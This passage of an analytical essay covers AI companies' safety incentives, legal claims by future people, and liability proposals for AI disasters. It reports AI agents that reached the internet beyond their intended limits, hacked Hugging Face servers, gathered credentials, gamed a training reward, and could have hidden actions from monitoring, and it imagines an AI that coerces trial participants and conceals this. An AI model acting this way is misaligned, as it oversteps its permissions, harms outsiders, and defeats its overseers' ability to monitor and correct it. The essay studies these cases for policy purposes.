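The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, and staff who fear for their own lives would make their company more careful, but not nearly as careful as everyone else would want. In the safety-spending model, valuing the lives of 5,000 staff at $10 million each raises the company's best budget only from $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion. Most people would value their own life more highly than that. At $1 billion per life, the budget rises to $4.1 billion, and the remaining risk is about 1 in 6,000.

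Concern for strangers could have a much larger effect. If the company's leaders give the losses of living people a thousandth of the weight they give the company's own, they will spend $6.7 billion and reduce the risk to 1 in 83,000. Askell and colleagues find it implausible that AI companies care only about profit. They treat that assumption as a worst case, and warn that it can become self-fulfilling if everyone reasons from it. They also point out that technology workers have shown they care about the effects of what they build.

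Staff can push for safety by threatening to leave, because a company can't easily replace them, but this doesn't always work. OpenAI had a separate team, called Superalignment, for the long-term control of powerful AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results favour this sort of division of labour. Tan notes that the team's two leaders resigned in 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Once worried employees have left, those who remain may be less inclined to object.

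A company's reputation also gives it a reason to be careful, but mainly about faults that people can see. A company that skips a search for hidden power-seeking keeps its good reputation unless something goes wrong, and if that failure is permanent, its reputation no longer matters by then.

### Bad incentives or mistaken beliefs

Developers might also take too much risk because they underestimate it. The interviewer Daniel Filan raises this possibility with the law professor Gabriel Weil in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. Filan notes that many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, and that a catastrophe would be very bad for the companies too, so perhaps they have enough reason to be careful and are simply wrong about the odds. Weil replies that a company would lose orders of magnitude less than the world would.

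Which of them is right depends on the size of the risk. The company discussed earlier would break even at a 10% risk, and living people at about one in a million. At any risk between those two, a perfectly informed company would go ahead even though living people would want it to stop. Above 10%, even a selfish company should stop, so a release would suggest that it had misjudged the risk or feared a rival. Filan's challenge is therefore strongest for a single release with a very high risk. A 10% risk from AI as a whole is compatible with a much lower risk from each system, as Weil's questions in the interview imply.

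The two problems also interact in the safety-spending model. Suppose the initial risk is 1%, but the company believes it is 1 in 10,000. If the company bears only its own loss, it spends nothing and the risk stays at 1%. If its belief is corrected but it still bears only its own loss, it cuts the risk to 1 in 1,000. If it keeps the mistaken belief but has to bear the losses of living people, it spends $9 billion and cuts the risk to 1 in 820,000. In this example, better incentives help far more than better information, because the losses are so large that even a company that underestimates the risk has reason to spend heavily on safety.

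But incentives can't help if a company thinks the risk is practically zero. If it puts the risk at 1 in 100 million, it spends nothing on prevention even when it bears everyone's losses. Weil accepts that liability alone wouldn't do much to a company led by people who reject the idea of existential risk, and gives the AI scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an example. He would require companies to buy insurance, so that they also have to convince a more cautious insurer. Filan suspects that insurers might not know what to look for either. Weil concedes that a developer could still release a dangerous system that everyone had good reason to think was safe, and that only an outright ban would prevent this.

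Mistaken beliefs can also result from bad incentives. A company has to pay for the tests that would show how dangerous its system is, and bad results may force it to delay a profitable product. If the company would bear little of the harm from a failure, it has little reason to run those tests, and it may then sincerely believe that its system is safe.

### What OpenAI did before and after the Hugging Face attack

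In July 2026, OpenAI's agents failed in a way that was misaligned and power-seeking but still small enough to study. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had meant most of the agents to work alone and without the internet. The agents instead turned an internal software store into a message board, found a way online, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets.

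Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. This is much better evidence for instrumental convergence than the hide-and-seek experiment Carlsmith cited, because these agents were working on real computer systems and nobody had told them to acquire this access. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is still a long way from seeking permanent control, and many already had the answer but had wrongly concluded that the grader would require more.

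OpenAI also had plenty of warning before the attack. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June, Axios reports, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the software store and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

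These agents left messages where staff could find them, which suggests that power-seeking systems may show some sign before they are dangerous. A more capable system might hide its activity, so OpenAI can't rely on getting as much warning next time.

The incident gives some support to Filan. OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so they seem to have made an honest mistake. But how closely to monitor the agents was partly a spending decision. After the attack, OpenAI said it would put significantly more computing power into monitoring their reasoning, and it could have done so earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their investigation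 can't show why staff let the tests continue in May and June.

Training had encouraged some of the behaviour, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, because the training measured whether the software worked but not how the agent had obtained it.

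OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and delayed its largest training runs. Tan's model predicts that such limited disasters won't slow a race, because the winner still takes the prize. But OpenAI did slow down, and in September it slowed again, halting training of its most capable models after another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing flaws that teams of agents had found by trying to break out. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

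These decisions probably cost OpenAI a lot of money, and they are hard to explain if it cares only about beating its rivals. But they all followed failures that people had seen and could trace to its models. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena, and customers would soon notice a product that exceeded its instructions. It is harder to tell how OpenAI would respond to a danger that only its own researchers could see. METR and Redwood reported in October that they had found a flaw in its internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not checked this.

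### Why companies ask each other to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. It also suggests that Anthropic worried less about the direct cost of stopping than about who would overtake it.

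In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that he feared a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In October, the company circulated a draft law that would let the US government, with a judge's approval, block a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. President Trump had dismissed calls to slow down as coming from "negative forces", and Congress had passed no federal AI law.

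Refusing to stop alone while asking for a law to stop everyone is consistent with preferring a joint pause to a race. A more cynical explanation is that a leading company may gain from rules that are expensive for smaller rivals, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. A company also gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by slowing down. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of a willingness to give something up, although they were short and came after its own agents had misbehaved.

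Many experts consider competition a serious danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts gave competitive dynamics an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and ranked it among the five most severe risks. They thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, and that users and the public were the most exposed.

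This survey supports the view that the people making the decisions aren't those who would suffer most, but it doesn't measure how much that affects what companies do. It counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low threshold, so the 16.6% is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. More encouragingly, if companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts still put five of them above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not one of the five. They seem to think racing is easier to reduce than, for example, the danger from AI-assisted weapons.

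### Whether a company's structure can change its incentives

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Both are registered in Delaware, where the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This allows them to spend more on safety than would be profitable. But it doesn't make the company pay for harm to outsiders, and only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. Courts will also generally accept a decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in it.

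Anthropic added another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company announced the trust in 2023, it said five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees don't lose money if the company earns less, so they can appoint directors who care about other people's losses. This could matter a great deal, because in the safety-spending model, giving those losses a weight of one thousandth nearly triples the budget.

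Choosing directors gives the trust only a slow way to influence a particular release, and the trustees depend on the company for much of what they know about its systems. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The founders' opposition might make such a change difficult, but the safeguard would then depend largely on the founders.

Directors who care about everyone may still decide to race, because the more losses they count, the more they value beating a rival they consider less safe (the saviour premium). If their system really is safer, racing may be their best choice. But the rival's directors could believe the same about their own system, and at least one board would be wrong. Neither a public purpose nor independent trustees would correct that mistake.

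Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation and had its trust when it weakened its promise to pause. Its structure might have failed to protect the promise from commercial pressure. Or its directors might have concluded that stopping alone would let a less careful company take the lead. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if Anthropic were far ahead of its rivals and still lacked adequate safeguards, because it would then have no close rival to justify continuing, and stopping would cost it a great deal of money.

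## Why future people have no claim in law and who may speak for them

A court might make a company pay for the harm it risks if neither the market nor its directors do. Suppose a company releases an AI system in 2030, people permanently lose control to it in 2035, and a woman born in 2060 wants compensation for the freedom she never had. She would have trouble meeting each of the five requirements for winning: standing (the right to bring the case), a duty that the company owed her, proof that the company caused her loss, a way to measure that loss, and a court that can enforce the judgment.

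### Suing over a release before one's birth

US federal courts grant standing only to someone with a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. The injury must trace back to the defendant, and a court order must be able to remedy it. In 2030 the woman has no injury because she doesn't exist, and anyone who sues on her behalf usually has to show an injury of their own. By 2060 she has an injury and can sue, but no court order can undo the release.

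Companies generally owe a duty of care to people they could foreseeably injure. Courts disagree about whether that duty covers people not yet conceived. In 1977 the Supreme Court of Illinois let a girl sue a hospital that had given her mother the wrong type of blood about eight years before the girl was conceived. In 1991 New York's highest court refused to let a girl sue a drug company over injuries she traced to a pregnancy drug her grandmother had taken, because it wanted to keep liability within manageable limits. If liability stops after a generation or two, it excludes nearly everyone who could live in the future.

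A time limit could also end the claim. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, for example, a manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after it puts a product on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The woman would be born five years after the longer limit expired.

To prove causation, she would have to show that she would be free if this company had not released its system. The company could reply that a rival was six months behind and would have caused the same disaster. To measure her loss, the court would have to compare her life with the one she would have had if the release, 30 years before her birth, had never happened.

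Finally, a future claimant needs a working court, and an AI system that has taken control may ignore judges. Even a lesser disaster could overwhelm the courts. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from AI would exceed any single state's capacity to provide a remedy. Even a small case can be difficult when it crosses borders. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He never sued, but his complaint raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws would apply. Money for compensation would also run out. If a company worth $1 trillion paid out its full value to everyone now alive, each person would get about $120, and nothing would be left for anyone born later.

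### The non-identity problem

The company can also argue in its defence that the woman would never have existed without the release, so the release cannot have made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of it.

Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, a split-second delay would probably have led to a different child. Any decision that changes how large numbers of people live therefore changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and soon changes who is born. Parfit doubted that many people alive today would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

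In one of his examples, a community decides to use up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Quality of life is slightly higher for about two centuries and then falls a great deal. The people who live through the decline would not exist if the community had conserved its resources, because their ancestors would have had different children. If their lives are still worth living, the decision was not bad for any of them. On a person-affecting view, the community therefore did nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe.

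Releasing a powerful AI system would change people's jobs, homes and relationships at least as much as railways did, so by 2060 the people being born would probably all be different from those who would have been born without the release. The only future people whose identities the release could not change are the roughly 100 million babies already in the womb when it happens.

Some philosophers accept that choices like the community's are not wrong. Many more reject the person-affecting view and judge such choices at least partly by total wellbeing. A legislator or regulator can use that standard to forbid a release because it would make the future worse, but it doesn't help the woman in court, who has to show that she herself lost something.

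Others argue that a company can harm or wrong someone without making her worse off. On this view, she has a complaint if the company recklessly created a world in which she has no say over her own life, even if that life is worth living. This is her best argument, but a court that accepted it would have to set damages without comparing two lives, perhaps by awarding a fixed sum for the violation of a right.

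Another reply relies on probability. Suppose that in 2030 this particular woman had a 1-in-a-trillion chance of being born, whether or not the company released its system, and that the release halved the wellbeing she would have if she were born. The release then halved her expected wellbeing, so judged in advance, it was bad for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that this reply solves only some versions of the problem. It also suits a regulator deciding in 2030 better than a judge in 2060, who knows that she exists and wouldn't have existed without the release.

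### Wrongful-life claims

Courts have faced a version of the company's defence in wrongful-life claims, in which a disabled child sues a doctor whose mistake led to the child's birth. In *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), heard by the High Court of Australia, Alexia Harriton sued a doctor who had wrongly assured her mother during the pregnancy in 1980 that she did not have rubella. Alexia was born blind, deaf and severely disabled, and would need care for the rest of her life. Both sides agreed that the doctor had been negligent and that, with proper advice, her mother would have ended the pregnancy.

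The trial judge held that compensation would require him to compare Alexia's life with never having been born, which he called "an impossible exercise". The High Court rejected her appeal by six votes to one. Stretton (2006), in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James*, attributes the result to the impossibility of that comparison and to legal policy, and argues that neither justified it. Most courts elsewhere have also rejected such claims. France's highest civil court allowed one in 2000, but parliament reversed the rule two years later.

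Parents are in a stronger position. Three years before Harriton, the same Australian court had let the parents of an unplanned child claim the cost of raising the child after a doctor's negligence. They would have existed either way, so the court could compare their position with and without the mistake. (Alexia's parents never sued, and by the time of her appeal they were out of time.)

The woman born in 2060 has a better case than Alexia in one respect, because the AI company caused the loss of control, while the doctor did not give Alexia's mother rubella. The woman's case is closer to that of the girl in Illinois. By Parfit's reasoning, a blood transfusion eight years earlier had almost certainly changed which child the mother conceived, but the court didn't treat that as an obstacle. Judges seem to overlook non-identity unless the claimant's birth is an obvious result of the mistake.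 A sympathetic court could overlook it for the woman too, leaving the time limit and the lack of a working court as her main difficulties.

### After extinction and after a loss of control

Extinction would leave no claimants and no courts, so even if people who never come to exist had a legal right to compensation, no one could enforce it. A guardian could act for them only before the extinction, and would have to persuade a court that people who may never exist can have rights.

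A lasting loss of control would give many people grounds for complaint. At first, nearly all of them would be people who were alive at the time of the release, and the non-identity problem doesn't affect their claims. But at today's birth rate, people born later would number nearly 4 billion within 30 years, and after a little over a century they would be the only people left.

If courts applied the reasoning in Harriton strictly, the company would owe nothing to any of these future people. In the earlier example, loss of control costs each person the equivalent of $1 million. The total is $8.2 quadrillion for the people now alive, and $10^22 if another 10^16 people are born. The non-identity defence would remove more than 99.999% of that larger total, even if the courts worked perfectly.

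### The climate cases that come closest

Claims brought after the harm has occurred have little chance of success, so the more promising ones ask a court to act beforehand, as climate lawsuits do. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* (Pedersen and Sulyok, 2024) reports that cases relying on the interests of future generations, and favourable judgments in them, rose sharply in number over the preceding five years.

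| Case | Who brought it | What the court held | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Minors Oposa* (Philippines, 1993) | 44 children, for themselves and for unborn generations, against the environment minister | They could sue on behalf of both | The case could proceed, but the government restricted logging before any final decision |
| *Neubauer* (Germany, 2021) | Mostly young people, some of them from Bangladesh and Nepal, against the German state | The climate law left too much of the burden for after 2030 | Parliament had until the end of 2022 to set later targets in more detail |
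| *Juliana* (United States, 2015–2025) | 21 young people, and future generations through the climate scientist James Hansen, against the federal government | The claimants had no standing, because courts could not provide the remedy they wanted | The case ended without a trial |
| *Held* (Montana, 2020–2024) | 16 young people, against the state | A ban on considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews violated the state constitution | The ban fell |
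| Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (2025) | The UN General Assembly, which asked for it | States must try to prevent significant harm to the climate, and may owe compensation if they don't | No state had to do anything directly, because the opinion is not binding |

*Minors Oposa* went furthest in recognising the unborn. According to The Ecologist's *Climate justice*, the lawyer Antonio Oposa named three of his own children among the claimants and sent the judges an American scholar's work on fairness between generations. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* lists the case as one of only a handful in which a court has granted future generations standing. But the living children had enough at stake to sue on their own account, so it is unclear how much including the unborn added to the case. One law journal article called the case a "Pyrrhic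 victory".

In *Neubauer*, the German court stated explicitly that the unborn had no rights of their own. *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (Nolan, 2024) explains that the young claimants had standing because weak climate targets could force drastic emission cuts on them from 2031 and so restrict their freedom later in life. The constitution also requires the state to preserve the natural foundations of life for future generations, but the claimants' standing was based on their own rights.

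The American judges in *Juliana* accepted in 2020 that climate change was injuring at least some of the young people, but ruled two to one that a court could not design and supervise a national plan to cut emissions. Naming future generations as a claimant did not change the ruling. The *Held* claimants asked for much less. Montana's constitution promises a clean and healthful environment to present and future generations, but the claimants won by showing harm to themselves.

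The International Court of Justice told states to take the interests of future generations into account when making and carrying out climate policy, but it did not say that future people could enforce this.

These cases therefore depend heavily on living claimants, most of them young. Pedersen and Sulyok point out that scientists now expect severe climate effects within 15 to 20 years, which probably helped persuade judges. They still think the idea of future generations mattered, because courts used it to justify new duties on states. In 2024, in a case brought by older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the fair sharing of burdens between generations when it set out Switzerland's duties, though it gave future people no right to representation.

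Living people can also bring a claim for losing something they hoped to pass on. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee faulted Australia for failing to protect Torres Strait Islanders from climate change, partly because that failure prevented them from handing down their culture. An AI release that risked extinction would threaten every culture, so living people could make the same complaint about it without having to speak for the unborn.

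Invoking the unborn may even weaken a case. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *No standing before the law* advises American claimants to prove present, concrete damage instead. It warns that a conservative court might otherwise start weighing the rights of the unborn against those of living people. Nolan reports a related concern that rights for the unborn could affect reproductive rights.

Courts also tend to protect only their own country's future people. The claimants from Bangladesh and Nepal had standing in *Neubauer*, but the court found that Germany had violated only the rights of claimants living in Germany. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, but most leading developers are in the United States or China, so most of those at risk would have to sue in a foreign court.

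### Companies have paid no damages in these cases

All five proceedings concerned states, and none led to damages from a company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions, after letting environmental groups represent present and future residents of the Netherlands. An appeal court set the order aside in 2024. Even if the order had survived, it would have changed Shell's conduct without compensating anyone.

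The Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya came closer to making a company pay for harm before it happened. He asked the German energy company RWE to cover about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial flood, matching its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 a German appeal court accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe such costs, but rejected his claim because the chance of a flood reaching his house was only about 1% over 30 years.

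That reasoning would be a serious obstacle to a similar claim against an AI developer. A release with a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction is far too dangerous for living people, but that risk is a tenth of the one the court thought too small. A court might accept a lower probability when the outcome is much worse. It would also have to decide whether the 1-in-1,000 figure was right, which is harder than estimating the danger from a known glacial lake.

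### What legal scholars think is possible

Law professors are more open to claims by future people than these results suggest. For *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martinez and Winter (2022) surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. 74.5% agreed that the law offers feasible and predictable ways to influence the future at least 100 years ahead, and 40.9% agreed for at least 1,000 years ahead.

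The Environmental Law Institute reports that 68% of respondents saw a reasonable basis under existing law for giving standing to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% for people living later than that. The figures were 74% for the environment and 59% for animals. For tort law, which covers most claims for injury, 73% thought it could predictably influence the future 100 years ahead, but only 33% thought so for 1,000 years. Of the seven particular dangers in the survey, AI had the lowest figure, at 56%, compared with 84% for climate change.

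These figures are weak evidence about what judges would do. A scholar can think an argument reasonable and still expect it to lose, and scholars who care about future generations may have been more willing to answer. Influencing the distant future is also different from improving it. A commenter on Martinez and Winter's article objected that legislators cannot foresee events well enough to define a violation of a duty to the future, so they mostly write mission statements. This objection applies more strongly to a general duty to posterity than to a specific rule, such as a ban on releasing an AI system that has failed certain tests.

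### Why elected governments neglect distant harm

Martinez and Winter also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects different groups and how much it should. Both the academics and a separate sample of more than 1,000 American adults wanted the law to protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. Conservatives and liberals agreed on this. If voters really want this protection, we might expect politicians to offer it.

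One reason they don't is that giving a high number in a survey costs nothing, whereas protection has to compete with other uses of taxes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the next decade, and a government can halve it with an expensive safety programme. If the next election is four years away, there is only about a 0.2% chance that the programme will prevent a catastrophe before then. Even if it does, voters may never know, but they will certainly notice the tax that funds it.

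In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found evidence that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation saved roughly $15 in later damage. Floods and storms had struck many times before, but voters have much less experience to go on when they judge whether a government is preventing an AI catastrophe.

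Martinez and Winter think common mental habits make the problem worse. People worry more easily about dangers they can remember, and they don't care a million times more about a loss that is a million times larger. Politicians and judges share these habits. Elections aren't the only cause of neglect. In a lecture for the Australian Treasury, Leigh recounts how the Norse settlement in Greenland, which had no modern elections, died out after its people kept raising cattle as the climate cooled, while their Inuit neighbours lived by fishing and hunting.

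Giving young people more votes would help only a little. A 16-year-old may live another 70 years and so has more reason than a pensioner to care about 2090, but no more personal stake in what happens in 2300.

### Commissioners, ombudsmen and a UN declaration

Some governments have tried to correct this neglect by promising to protect future people or appointing someone to speak for them. By 2021, about two in five national constitutions mentioned future generations. *Protecting Future People's Future* (Alemanno, 2024) calls these and similar commitments unfulfilled promises.

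Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, call on private polluters to stop, and take part in court cases. In 2012 a new law merged his office into the general ombudsman's, where a deputy now speaks for future generations but mostly has to persuade his superior to act. A legislature that creates a guardian for future people can weaken that guardian whenever it becomes inconvenient, and future people can't vote against the change.

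Hungary's constitution has had a clearer effect. In 2018 the Constitutional Court blocked a bill that would have let people drill certain wells without a permit, partly because the state must preserve water for future generations. The President had referred the bill to the court. This suggests that a duty to future people can work if the constitution specifies what the state must protect and an official has the power to enforce it.

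Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act, passed in 2015, requires public bodies to consider the long term and created a commissioner to advise and review them. These bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations or give a good reason for not doing so, but the commissioner cannot fine them or veto their decisions. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure because she thought its duties were too general for a court to enforce in that way.

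The best-known sign of the Act's influence is the Welsh government's decision in 2019 to cancel a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner had argued against the motorway, but the First Minister cited its cost and the damage to the environment, so he might have cancelled it anyway. According to Pedersen and Sulyok, the Act's defenders think that critics focus too much on whether it is enforceable, and that the Act can create the conditions for hope. They may be right, but hope alone is unlikely to make a company delay a profitable product.

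Under Welsh guidance, public bodies should look at least 10 years ahead, and preferably 25. That would be long enough to notice many of the dangers of advanced AI, but it would leave out most of the people who would lose from a permanent catastrophe, since only about 3 billion people will be born in the next 25 years.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. Governments promised to take the interests of future generations into account and agreed to review their progress in 2028. They also noted a proposal for a special envoy. The declaration creates no court or penalty, and nobody can sue a government for ignoring it.

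None of these bodies has stopped or delayed the release of an AI system, and none of the lawsuits above concerned AI. The Welsh duties apply only to public bodies in Wales, and the Hungarian deputy has no authority over developers in California. The UN has come closest to the subject. The summit that adopted the declaration also adopted a Global Digital Compact that covers AI governance, and the General Assembly has since created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither the panel nor the dialogue represents future people or can order a company to hold back a dangerous system.

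## Liability for AI disasters and the proposal to charge for near misses

People alive today can sue over an AI disaster in their own names, as long as they and the courts survive it. How much they can win depends on the kind of claim and on how much money the developer has. No court could make a company pay after human extinction, so Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay when such a disaster nearly happens.

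### What living victims can claim now

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and 20 patients suffer serious injuries. Their most obvious claim is negligence, which would require them to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have protected them. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that courts consider only a narrow range of precautions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. Likewise, the patients could argue that the developer skipped a standard safety test, but probably not that it should have kept the system off the market. A developer that ran all the usual tests would probably win, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

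Product liability looks more promising, because the patients can sue over the system instead of the company's conduct. But as Weil explained on AXRP, they would usually have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented their injuries. They can't do that if nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. The system must also count as a product, not a service, and the developer must have sold it, so a company that runs an agent only for itself may escape liability. Courts have started to accept that AI can be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead.

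The third option is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for any harm this causes, however careful he was. Weil thinks judges could treat the training and release of powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way, with a fairly small change to the law. He doesn't expect this soon, because judges would first have to be convinced that software can be that dangerous. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that existing state law could adapt to AI, but he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

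Even a successful claim may undervalue a death. In almost every US state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil notes that this rule, taken literally, would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left. He doubts any court would apply it that literally, but he wants states to change it.

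### A company that cannot pay

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that someone who could not pay for all the harm he might cause takes too little care, does too much of the dangerous activity, and has less reason to buy insurance. This is the judgment-proof problem, and the mill owner who skipped the second wall around his waste tank had it. For a company worth $1 trillion, a disaster that costs $2 trillion and one that costs $82 quadrillion are the same financial loss.

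Shavell also found that this problem weakens strict liability more than it weakens negligence. Suppose the company faces a 1% risk of a $10 trillion disaster, and a precaution costing $8 billion would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the company's expected payment from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the company skips it, although it would save everyone else an expected $50 billion. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution therefore saves the company the whole $10 billion in expected payments, so the company takes it.

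This works only if a court can identify the right precaution. In AI, it often can't, which is one reason Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability. He adds that negligence rewards companies only for adopting well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability also gives them a reason to look for new ones. Both arguments are good when the company can pay the damages in full. For larger harms, Shavell's result suggests keeping a negligence claim available as well, at least where everyone agrees on a precaution.

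### New laws and bills

In spring 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered Senate Bill 3444, which would have limited AI developers' liability for disasters. A developer would not have been liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion of property damage, if it had published safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would have created odd incentives, since a developer could have owed a great deal for seriously injuring 99 people but might have owed nothing for injuring 100.

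Illinois enacted a different bill, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). From 2028, the largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors to check that they follow their own plans. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that lawmakers added a statement that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million, or 0.0003% of the value of a $1 trillion company. The audits may still help future claimants, because a developer that ignored its own published plan is easier to accuse of negligence.

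Members of Congress have proposed making it easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business using someone else's system could ask to leave a case if the developer is available and solvent.
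- A 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would excuse claimants from describing a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes.
- In September 2026, Hawley announced a further bill on rogue AI agents. It would make companies liable for reckless design, and users liable for reckless deployment.
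- In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Of these provisions, only the rule on solvent developers deals with companies that can't pay, and it helps only if the business using the system is richer than the developer. Hawley's newer bill would help victims least if they had to prove recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence.

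According to The Straits Times, the thresholds in Anthropic's draft law (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage) determine when the government could block a model, not what its developer would owe. Weil warns that judges sometimes interpret safety regulation as replacing the right to sue, so he wants any new federal law to preserve that right explicitly.

The European Union has gone further on product liability than on negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2024 Product Liability Directive remains and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI,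 as a product and doesn't require claimants to prove negligence. A court can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too difficult to prove.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer of a misaligned AI could make the same argument if the system hid its goals from the best tests available at the time.

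### Weil's charge for a near miss

None of these rules makes a company pay for a risk of extinction, so Weil would use punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. When a system causes limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would have courts charge the company for the catastrophe it risked.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The system was clearly misaligned, and a more patient one might have behaved well until it could do something far worse. If the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, this comes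 to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

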